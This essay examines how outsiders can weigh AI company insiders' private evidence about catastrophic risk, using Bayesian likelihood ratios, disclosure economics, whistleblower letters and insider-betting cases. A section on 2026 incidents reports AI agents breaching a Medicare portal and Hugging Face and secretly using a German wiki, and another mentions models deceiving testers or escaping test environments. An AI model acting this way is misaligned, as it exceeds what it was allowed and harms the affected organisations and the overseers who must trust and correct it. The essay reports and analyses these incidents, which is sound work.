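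This knowledge bears directly on catastrophic risk, so it should change employees' estimates more than anything else they learn at work. Some employees Shlegeris knows moderately changed their views on the risk of misalignment after seeing how their company trains models and deals with problems, but others told him that the private information made little difference.

He puts knowledge of new models' capabilities second. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. An early version of o1, its first reasoning model, existed at least ten months before the release in September 2024. Competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos one month after its staff began using the model, although the company had no plans at the time to release it. Early access doesn't always help people foresee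 what will happen. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it.

Shlegeris ranks technical secrets about algorithms and model design last. The best models that anyone can download aren't far behind the ones that companies keep to themselves, which suggests that the secrets aren't decisive. Most of what researchers know about misalignment also doesn't depend on such details. He does list three exceptions:

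- Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before Google DeepMind published them. The laws would have helped outsiders predict AI progress.
- OpenAI staff probably knew long before others that more training by trial and error on multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains.
- OpenAI was secretive at first about training models to reason step by step in words, which became very important for both capability and safety.

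Only the second of these would have made a forecaster expect slower progress. An employee's secret knowledge can be reassuring, although someone who hears that it exists might assume it is alarming.

One reader of the post objected that companies have kept many trade secrets from outside researchers, and that people inside start working on an idea years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. That would make the lead longer than 2.5 months for some purposes. Another suggested that employees who are sure their company has the answer may ignore outside research on the same problem, which would leave them more confident than outsiders but in some ways less informed.

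### Why the lead could grow

Shlegeris expects insiders' lead over outsiders to shrink at first, because competition makes it costly to hold back a good model. He expects it to grow later if AI starts to speed up AI research and one company pulls ahead. That company would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own research. Its products might also reveal less about the models behind them, and staff might stop gossiping.

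Each month of lead would matter more as well. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to one month, someone with the same 2.5-month lead would see AI that can handle tasks almost six times as long. Shlegeris worries that outsiders would then be least informed at the most important time. Laws could help keep them informed. He cites California's SB 53, which requires companies to report to a state agency every three months on the risks from models they use internally.

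An employee's confident estimate may therefore deserve more weight in a few years than it does now, even if the evidence she can share is no better.

### Bets on company secrets

People have apparently used private information about AI companies to make money. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on the betting site Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, according to The Information. The bettors may have worked at OpenAI or just been lucky. On a site with many users, some will always win by luck, and journalists don't write about the bets that lose.

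Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI, which told staff in early 2026 that it had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* also describes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions held by 60 accounts. Thirteen accounts with no previous activity, all opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's web browser, bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. OpenAI didn't reveal the employee's name or trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those accounts belonged to that person.

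A larger case followed at Google. On 27 May 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges alleging that a security engineer at the company made $1.2 million on Polymarket by using confidential data about what people search for. According to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026), one of his bets was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of 2025, when the market odds of this were close to zero. Google says he used a tool open to all its employees. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that in September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges.

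If the allegations are true, the engineer is a real-life version of the forecaster who saw the first coin toss.

All these bets were about near-term events that a company controlled or could already see in its own records. An employee who knows a product's launch date has nearly the whole answer to the question, but nobody at an AI company can look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The bets therefore show that some insiders have valuable private information, but they are very weak evidence of whether insiders are good at estimating long-term risks.

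Prediction markets could in principle let the public learn from such information without seeing it, much as the economist learned from the engineer's 36%. Polymarket's chief executive has praised his site for giving people a financial reason to share what they know. But OpenAI and Google forbid their staff to bet using confidential information, and prosecutors now treat some of these bets as fraud, so outsiders can't count on prices to reflect what employees think.

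### How late news of AI incidents reached the public

Employees may also know about incidents in which an AI system acted without permission. These are more relevant to catastrophic risk than release dates are. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many such incidents in 2026, often months after they happened. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, mostly from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

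| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breached the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

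Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reported on 24 September that the prime minister had complained that OpenAI took too long to disclose the breach. OpenAI's staff knew about it for only part of the 83 days. They found it while reviewing records of past training and testing, so the evidence was in the company's files for up to 54 days, perhaps without anyone noticing it. Some staff then knew for at least 29 days before the company told Australia. An employee who said in July that she had seen no sign of such a breach could have been honest.

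Other incidents followed the same pattern. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 incidents that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most from May or June. The four newest reports described events in June, three of which OpenAI did not learn about until August or September. The delays may be getting shorter, since the most recent of the 19 happened on 6 October and was public within ten days.

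OpenAI was also slow to notice a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, which it disclosed on 21 July. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had missed it for a week, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

Anthropic also found its first three cases by searching old records, and disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 9 September it announced a fourth. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed this case, and that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. An employee with full access to the first search's results would therefore have undercounted the incidents.

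In one case, by contrast, staff seem to have known about an incident before the public did. OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki for about two months, and the site's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

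Disclosure rules only partly address these delays. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's code for AI companies requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and other serious harm within fifteen. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these deadlines run only from when the company becomes aware of the incident. The reports go to regulators, not the public.

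A few outsiders now see some of the evidence before the public does. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach, but let them review only about a week of events and spend only a few days in its offices. Anthropic later agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of its own incidents, during which its employees may share confidential information.

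An OpenAI employee who estimated catastrophic risk in August 2026 could therefore have based her estimate partly on incidents that almost nobody outside the company knew about. That would have been a good reason to disagree with outsiders at the time, but it became much weaker once the company published the reports. If she still disagrees with people who have read them, the incidents themselves can't explain much of the disagreement, though the two sides may interpret them differently.

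These delays could also be shorter than is typical, because they come only from incidents that eventually became public. Nobody can measure the delay for an incident that a company hasn't noticed or has chosen not to disclose.

### A capability that a model already had

Sometimes important evidence is missing because nobody has run the right test. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated how AI would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a language model matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

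Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to compare existing models with teams of virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the top team.

Someone who knew this one result but otherwise agreed with the median expert would have said 1.5% while her colleagues said 0.3%. They might have called her an alarmist, even though her estimate would have been right by their own reasoning. This is probably the clearest example in AI forecasting of private information making a justified estimate look overconfident.

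It also gives an idea of how much one important fact can change an estimate, because the result raised the estimate fivefold. Explaining the 250-fold gap between the sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates of existential catastrophe would take three or four separate facts with that much effect, all pointing the same way and unknown to the other side. That is possible, but it is a lot to expect from a lead of 2.5 months.

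An OpenAI employee with access to the model would still have needed the virologists' scores to know the result, and those had to come from people outside the company. The experts were also predicting how they would react, and some might have found reasons to doubt the test once they saw the result.

The risk also depends on safeguards. The median expert thought that protections on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%. So an employee who knows how well her company's protections work might have good reason to be less worried than an outsider who knows only that the model passed the test.

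### Do people with more access forecast differently?

Industry professionals on the LEAP panel made much the same forecasts as the other experts. If inside information changed people's forecasts much, theirs should have differed in a consistent direction.

This is a weak test of access, because just 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If all 20 expected very fast progress and the other 56 had the same spread of views as experts in general, the industry group's median would rise only from the 50th percentile of expert opinion to about the 68th. A modest difference between insiders and everyone else could easily go unnoticed. Still, AI company employees didn't differ much from other groups in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' survey on the economy either.

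The leaders of AI companies do have unusual views about when advanced AI will arrive. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that month that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was perhaps five to ten years away.

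The panel expected much slower change than Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030.

Leaders have more access to information than their staff, but probably not enough to explain why their forecasts differ from the panel's by years. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee gets more than half of the information that a chief executive has and an outside researcher like him lacks. If the employee is 2.5 months ahead of outsiders, the chief executive should be less than about five months ahead. Some leaders' forecasts also differ from each other's by years.

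The leaders may still prove more accurate than the panel, which underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and coding. But that wouldn't show they had used private information, because anyone who extended METR's published trend would also have beaten the panel's coding forecasts. Some leaders have also been too optimistic. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who leads xAI, called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. METR's record for the 80% horizon was only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

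### Access and incentives

Company leaders need investors, customers and recruits, and a forecast of fast progress helps attract all of them. People who already expected fast progress were also more likely to start an AI company. Either could make leaders expect faster progress than their staff do, even if leaders and staff had the same information.

Employees' incentives are more mixed. Many have reason to play down the danger, because they own shares in their company and may lose their jobs if they speak out about its problems. But a safety researcher's work looks more important if the danger is great. Anthropic's head of alignment science, whose estimate was more than 10%, probably sees more of the relevant evidence than almost anyone, but people who choose that job tend to be worried before they start.

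An outsider can allow for incentives by asking how likely an insider would be to make the same statement if the private evidence pointed the other way. Suppose a company's leader would publicly predict rapid progress 90% of the time if the company's evidence supported it, and 60% of the time if it didn't. The prediction then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the evidence supported rapid progress should raise that to 27% after hearing the prediction.

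Suppose a company with worrying evidence about safety would admit it 20% of the time, and a company without such evidence would say the same thing 4% of the time. The admission is then five times as likely from a company that has the evidence, so an outsider who saw a 20% chance that the company had it should raise that to 56%. The admission is much stronger evidence than the prediction, although a company with worrying evidence would usually stay silent.

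OpenAI made a statement of this kind on 16 September 2026, when it published six incident reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes the company as saying it did not believe the AI industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The statement goes against OpenAI's commercial interest in building larger models quickly. At the time, some of its staff already knew about incidents that the company didn't publish until October.

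But OpenAI was also under pressure. The wiki story had broken earlier that month, and members of Congress were asking what else the company hadn't disclosed, so it had reason to sound responsible whatever its private evidence showed. Its warning was also about the whole industry, which would hurt it less than a warning about its own models, especially if its competitors had to slow down too.

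## How can an outsider weigh a claim whose evidence is withheld?

An outsider who can't see an insider's evidence can still calculate how strong it would have to be to justify her estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Those are odds of 0.0038 to 1 and 0.0309 to 1, so moving from the lower estimate to the higher one takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 (0.0309 / 0.0038).

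The gap at the end of the 2023 study was much wider. The sceptics were at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, which are odds of 0.0012 to 1 and 0.25 to 1. Moving from the sceptics' odds to the concerned group's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208.

In the example of the basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin, the two-headed coin is 8 times as likely as the fair one to land heads three times in a row, and 256 times as likely to land heads eight times in a row.

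### What kind of fact could be that telling?

Suppose a piece of evidence is certain to turn up if a catastrophe is coming. Its likelihood ratio is 208 only if it has a 1 in 208 chance of turning up otherwise. Most alarming secrets probably fall short of this, because models can deceive their testers or break out of a test environment and engineers can notice and fix the problem before any catastrophe follows. A ratio of 8 is easier to reach because it allows a 1 in 8 chance. The discovery that a company's main safety method fails on its newest model might reach it.

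The sceptics' own answers show how high a ratio of 208 is. A finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown would raise their estimate only from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a ratio of about 10. To justify a move to 20%, a single secret would need a ratio about twenty times as large, unless the sceptics were wrong about how far the finding should move them. Eight independent facts would also be enough if each were twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not.

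A sceptic who claims to have reassuring private information faces the same test. Someone who starts at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 44 to reach 0.12%, but less than 5 to reach 20%. Reassuring secrets from one company also have a limited effect on the total risk, because other companies could still cause a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 20% and four companies are equally likely to cause the catastrophe. Proof that one of them will never cause it lowers the risk only to about 16%, while proof that one certainly will cause it raises the risk to 100%.

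### How often an estimate should rise that far

Imagine 100,000 unrelated questions on which a calibrated person starts at 0.12%. The event happens on 120 of them. Whenever she moves to 20%, the event must happen one time in five, so 120 events can support at most 600 such moves. She should therefore reach 20% on at most 0.6% of the questions:

share of cases ≤ starting estimate / new estimate = 0.12 / 20 = 0.6%

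The limit on her chance of ever reaching 20% holds however many reports she reads. Her chance of ever moving from 0.38% to 3% is at most about 13%.

An outsider can compare how often good evidence could lead someone to a high estimate with how often bias or noise does. If employees start with a well-calibrated estimate of 0.12%, good evidence should raise at most 0.6% of them to 20%, on average (0.12 divided by 20). If bias or noise raises another 5% of them to 20%, only about one in ten of the employees at 20% could be there because of good evidence.

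This limit gives little reason to doubt someone whose estimate has fallen. A person who starts at 20% can rationally drop to 0.12% up to 80% of the time, because she expects no catastrophe in 80% of cases. Whether her drop is justified depends on whether her evidence was strong enough to support it.

The limit also depends on people's initial estimates, and safety researchers at AI companies were often worried before they joined. An employee whose estimate rose from 10% to 20% after joining needs private evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.25 to justify the change. A sceptic at 0.12% who fully trusted that evidence should move to 0.27%. The rest of the gap between them comes from what the employee believed before she saw any private evidence, so an outsider should ask an insider for her earlier estimate as well as her present one.

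If 200 employees read the same alarming test report and all raise their risk estimates to 20%, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence. Suppose an outsider starts at 0.38% and hears two employees each cite evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. The outsider should move to 3% if the employees saw the same evidence, but to about 20% if they saw independent evidence.

### When silence counts as evidence

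Economists have studied what to conclude when someone could show evidence and doesn't. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but can't lie. If he keeps quiet, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller knows buyers will reason this way, so he reveals the true number.

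By this reasoning, an employee who wants people to worry, and could prove her case easily and without penalty, would do so. If she doesn't, her evidence is probably weak. Similarly, if a company could easily show that its safeguards work but doesn't, its safeguards probably work badly.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who knows many facts about his product, but only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding any of them. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no more favourable than the weakest one shown. Someone who reads an advocate's ten most alarming AI incidents should likewise assume that the others are no more alarming than the mildest of the ten.

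Silence is weak evidence that someone has nothing to show when that person isn't free to speak. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a worried employee has strong evidence. If employees with strong evidence would show it 95% of the time, her silence should lower that chance to about 5%. If a contract stops nine in ten of those who would otherwise show it, her silence should lower the chance only to about 48%. Safety concerns can also keep evidence private, since an employee who has seen a model explain how to make a weapon shouldn't publish the explanation.

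Some evidence requires too much background to explain to an outsider. Grossman's example is a doctor who can't describe his ulcer research to a patient without first teaching the patient medicine. The doctor may instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which the patient can't check. An engineer with years of experience training models has the same difficulty, so her failure to prove her case is only weak evidence against it.

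Silence from former staff can be misleading. William Saunders, who managed a research team at OpenAI, resigned in February 2024 and answered "No comment" when people asked why. A journalist then reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Saunders's silence was therefore very weak evidence that he had nothing to report.

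When people are free to share evidence, both sceptics and those concerned about AI risk should want it shared. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that if two people start from different priors, each should expect more informative evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to their own prior, on average. Suppose a test gives a warning 80% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% expects the result to lower a concerned person's estimate from 20% to about 15% on average. The concerned person expects it to raise the sceptic's estimate to about 0.17% on average. Someone who opposes sharing such evidence when sharing it would be safe and easy gives others a reason to doubt that she believes her own estimate.

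### What an interested person's word is worth

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an informed person whose interests differ from the listener's can credibly report only a range. The ranges become more informative as their interests get closer.

Suppose the level of danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. An employee knows the level and wants a listener to believe a figure 10 points too high. If he took her word for exact figures, she would add 10. If he subtracted 10 to correct for this, she would add 20. The most she can credibly tell him is whether the level is above or below 30. He then believes 65 if she says it is above and 15 if she says it is below. At a true level of exactly 30, she would like him to believe 40, which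 is equally far from 15 and 65, so she has no reason to lie whether the level is above or below 30. If she wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, she couldn't credibly tell him anything.

In this example, the employee's reassuring message is more precise than her alarming one, because "below 30" covers a much smaller range than "above 30". When a speaker wants to make the danger look small, the alarming message is the more precise one.

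*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and Grossman's no-lying rule as two extremes, with most real situations in between. Insiders' claims about AI also fall in between, because an employee can exaggerate today but may lose her reputation if the company's records later become public.

### What giving up money proves

*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that an informed person can sometimes convey more by destroying some of her own wealth as well as talking. The sacrifice makes her words more credible if it is worth making only for someone who means what she says.

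Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, came close to doing this. OpenAI's exit agreement let departing staff keep their equity only while the agreement remained in effect. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which put about $2 million of equity at stake, according to TIME. He estimated this at about 85% of his family's net worth.

He seems to have risked the money but not lost it. Quartz reports that OpenAI later said it had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that it would drop the non-disparagement clauses. His refusal is still just as strong evidence of sincerity, because that depends on what he expected to lose when he refused. But people who left afterwards had less to lose by criticising OpenAI, so their criticism is weaker evidence of sincerity than his was, and their silence is better evidence that they have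 little to criticise.

An outsider needs to judge how good an employee's evidence is as well as whether she is sincere. Suppose his own estimate is 0.38% and she says 3%. He thinks there is an even chance that she means it and, if she does, a one in four chance that her evidence is as strong as she believes. If it isn't, he would stay at 0.38%. He should therefore give her figure a weight of one-eighth, which raises his estimate to 0.71%. If she then gives up a fortune and removes all doubt that she means it, the weight doubles to a quarter and his estimate rises to 1.04%. No sacrifice can raise it further, because a sacrifice doesn't show how good her evidence is.

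Kokotajlo's forecasting record is better evidence of his accuracy. The technical predictions in his 2021 scenario held up well, and he made them before he joined OpenAI in 2022 and gained access to its secrets. He also said he quit because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle very advanced AI responsibly. An outsider could accept that judgement about people without changing their own view of how dangerous the technology is.

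### Resignations and the guesses they invite

In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI left in the several months up to August 2024. Resignations are costly signals too, but people also leave for better jobs or because they dislike their managers. An outsider would need to know what share of OpenAI's other researchers left over the same period to judge how strong this evidence is.

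Resignations can also distort surveys of the people who stay. Suppose ten members of a team put the risk at 20% and ten put it at 2%, for an average of 11%. If eight of the worried members leave, the average falls to 5% although nobody has changed their mind.

Outsiders often guess wrongly about what an insider knows. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman with the support of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The investor Marc Andreessen asked online "what did Ilya see?", and Elon Musk replied that something must have scared Sutskever, as Fortune (2023) reported. One obvious guess was that Sutskever had seen a frightening new AI.

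Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and undermining them. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he hadn't checked several of the claims with the people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His concerns about Altman may have been sincere and even correct, but an outsider who raised their estimate of extinction risk because of the firing would have been responding to evidence about Altman's treatment of his executives rather than about the dangers of AI.

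### Two letters from employees

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. They added that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public.

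The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to stop banning criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter is good evidence that private information exists, and the incidents that companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards support that conclusion. But the letter doesn't describe any of that information. A company whose secret tests were mostly reassuring would also have substantial non-public information, so the letter's central claim should barely change an outsider's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The signers' worry is also evidence, but the worry of the anonymous signers is hard to weigh because nobody can check what they had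 access to or whether they had all seen the same things.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, criticised the signers for asking for legal protection, arguing that they could simply speak out if they believed the danger was so great. His argument has some force against anyone who claims to know of an imminent catastrophe that disclosure would prevent, since any money she kept by staying quiet would soon be worth little to her. It is much weaker against someone who puts the risk at 3% or even 20% by 2100 and doubts that one leak would change it.

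The other letter came in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. An early count in thezvi's blog post about it, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The post takes the letter as proof that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next.

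The letter's wording supports a weaker reading, because it asks for the ability to slow down later, which someone who puts the risk at 1% could easily want. Signers also risked little, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. It had almost a hundred times as many signers as the 2024 letter, but that may reflect the lower risk of signing more than any new private evidence. Many signers were also reacting to the same public events, such as the Hugging Face breach, which outsiders could weigh for themselves.

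### Everyone has a stake

Equity gives employees a reason to protect their company's reputation, even after they leave. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about his vested equity, a "huge proportion of my net worth". He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs.

Safety organisations have a reason to overstate the danger, because donors give more when they think it is serious. Groups that test AI systems also need companies to give them access, which could make them less critical of those companies. Among the sceptics, Andreessen has ridiculed people who fear AI, but he is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI could lose money if governments restricted it. An academic who has called the risk absurd for ten years would find it embarrassing to change her mind.

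These motives don't show that anyone is wrong, but they make it more likely that people would say the same thing whatever their evidence showed. An outsider who discounts only one camp's claims will drift towards the other camp's view. Suppose each camp claims evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, in opposite directions. If he trusts both, the claims cancel out. If he ignores one camp because of its motives and trusts the other, he will change his odds eightfold for no good reason.

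Companies can also affect which evidence exists. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe how AI companies could hide or distort information about risks. They could influence what research gets done, control who sees it, shape how far people trust it or avoid acknowledging the risks. If a company never runs a test, its staff can honestly say they have seen no evidence of danger, so even full disclosure would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

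### What a confidential reviewer could establish

A trusted third party could look at secret evidence and tell the public how much it matters without revealing it. The Right to Warn signers wanted an independent organisation to hear employees' concerns, and Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

A reviewer could check whether the evidence is genuine, whether it matches the insider's description, and whether ten worried employees are relying on ten separate findings or the same one. He could also check whether a contract or a real danger prevents the insider from publishing the evidence. If neither does, her silence counts against her claim. Because the reviewer has seen it, the public no longer has to judge whether she is sincere.

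Reviewers would help most by publishing a likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe, instead of their own estimates. Suppose a company shows the same files to one sceptical and one concerned reviewer, and each records an estimate before and after. The sceptic moves from 0.12% to 0.48% and the concerned reviewer from 20% to 50%. Their estimates are still far apart, but both imply a ratio of about 4. An outsider at 0.38% who trusts them should move to about 1.5%. If the concerned reviewer's ratio had been 8 and the sceptic's 1, the outsider would learn that the two camps interpret this evidence differently, so publishing the files probably wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

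Reviewers can judge only the evidence they see. OpenAI let outside researchers review about a week of events from the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed an incident. A review of one company also leaves out its competitors. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften their findings, so it would be better if the company didn't choose the reviewer.

A company might also publish only the favourable reviews. To prevent this, it could announce each review before it starts and give the date the reviewers will report. If that date passed without a report, outsiders would know that the company was holding something back, and they could assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers do about an unlabelled box.

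## Do estimates move over time as informed estimates should?

An outsider can also learn from how an insider's estimate changes over time. Real evidence moves a person's beliefs and, on average, leaves her more certain. If her estimate keeps swinging but she stays just as unsure, she is probably reacting to something other than evidence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this idea into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence she saw.

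### Movement and uncertainty

The test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + ...

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It is also the Brier score that a calibrated forecaster expects when she says p. For a Bayesian, whatever kind of evidence arrives:

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

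When a belief changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). Posteriors average to the prior, so q averages p and the expression averages zero. The same holds for every later change. Once the answer is known, no uncertainty remains, so total movement should average p₀(1 − p₀), the initial uncertainty.

In the coin game, someone who watches both tosses starts with an estimate of 25% and an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, her estimate drops to 0% and stays there, a total movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, her estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 0.1875, the same as her initial uncertainty.

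Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%. This happens when people overreact to the latest news or forget what they learned earlier.

### Why one record proves little

Suppose a researcher's estimate of the risk from AI goes from 10% to 30% and back, twice. Each of the four changes is 0.2, so her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. Her uncertainty was only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at the start, and it is the same at the end.

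This looks bad, but 0.09 is an average, and some rational people will move more than that. At most 56% of Bayesians who start at 10% can move by 0.16 or more, because movement is never negative and a larger share would push the average above 0.09 (0.09 / 0.16 = 56%). The true maximum is lower, because this calculation assumes that everyone else doesn't move at all. But it is at least 20%, since a Bayesian at 10% can have a one-in-five chance of seeing evidence that takes her to 50%, and that single jump is a movement of 0.16.

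In a 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin derive a tighter limit. If a Bayesian starts at 10%, there is less than a 5% chance that the squared changes in her estimate will add up to more than 1.64. The researcher would need 42 of her 20-point swings to exceed that total.

A single record can't show that someone changes their estimate too little. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and has an even chance of avoiding one. If he avoids one, a rational observer's estimate rises from 50% to 100% in tiny daily steps, which add up to almost no movement as the test measures it. An AI expert whose estimate has barely changed in ten years could also be rational. The test also depends more on how people change their minds than on where they start, so someone with a badly mistaken prior can pass.

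### Forecasters, markets and the laboratory

The working paper applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. The excess was partly a personal trait. Among people who updated often, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

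Random errors in the reported numbers would also add movement, but explaining the whole excess would require errors with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%. Augenblick and Rabin think that is too large for reporting errors. They argue that if people's real beliefs fluctuate that much at random, the test is right to treat that as a flaw in their updating. The organisers paid these volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

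Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only slightly more than they should have during sports matches, by 4.6% with all trades included and by 1.2% with the smallest excluded. Forecasts from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little, although they were well calibrated. Good calibration doesn't guarantee the right amount of movement, because calibration compares each forecast with the outcome, not with earlier forecasts. For example, someone who forgets all but the latest piece of evidence can make perfectly calibrated forecasts that move far too much.

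The laboratory evidence comes from *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), in which 500 people received clues of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. People overreacted to weak clues, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to strong ones. The switch came at clues that should have moved them from 50% to 64%. The fitted curve implies that someone who should have moved to 90% moved only to about 83%, as if evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 had a ratio of 5.

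Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in sports betting and in options on the US stock market. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news was weak evidence about it, and too little near the end. Most AI news is weak evidence about what will happen by 2100, so people probably change their estimates of catastrophic risk too much after an ordinary week of headlines and too little after a major finding.

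### Expecting to be more worried later

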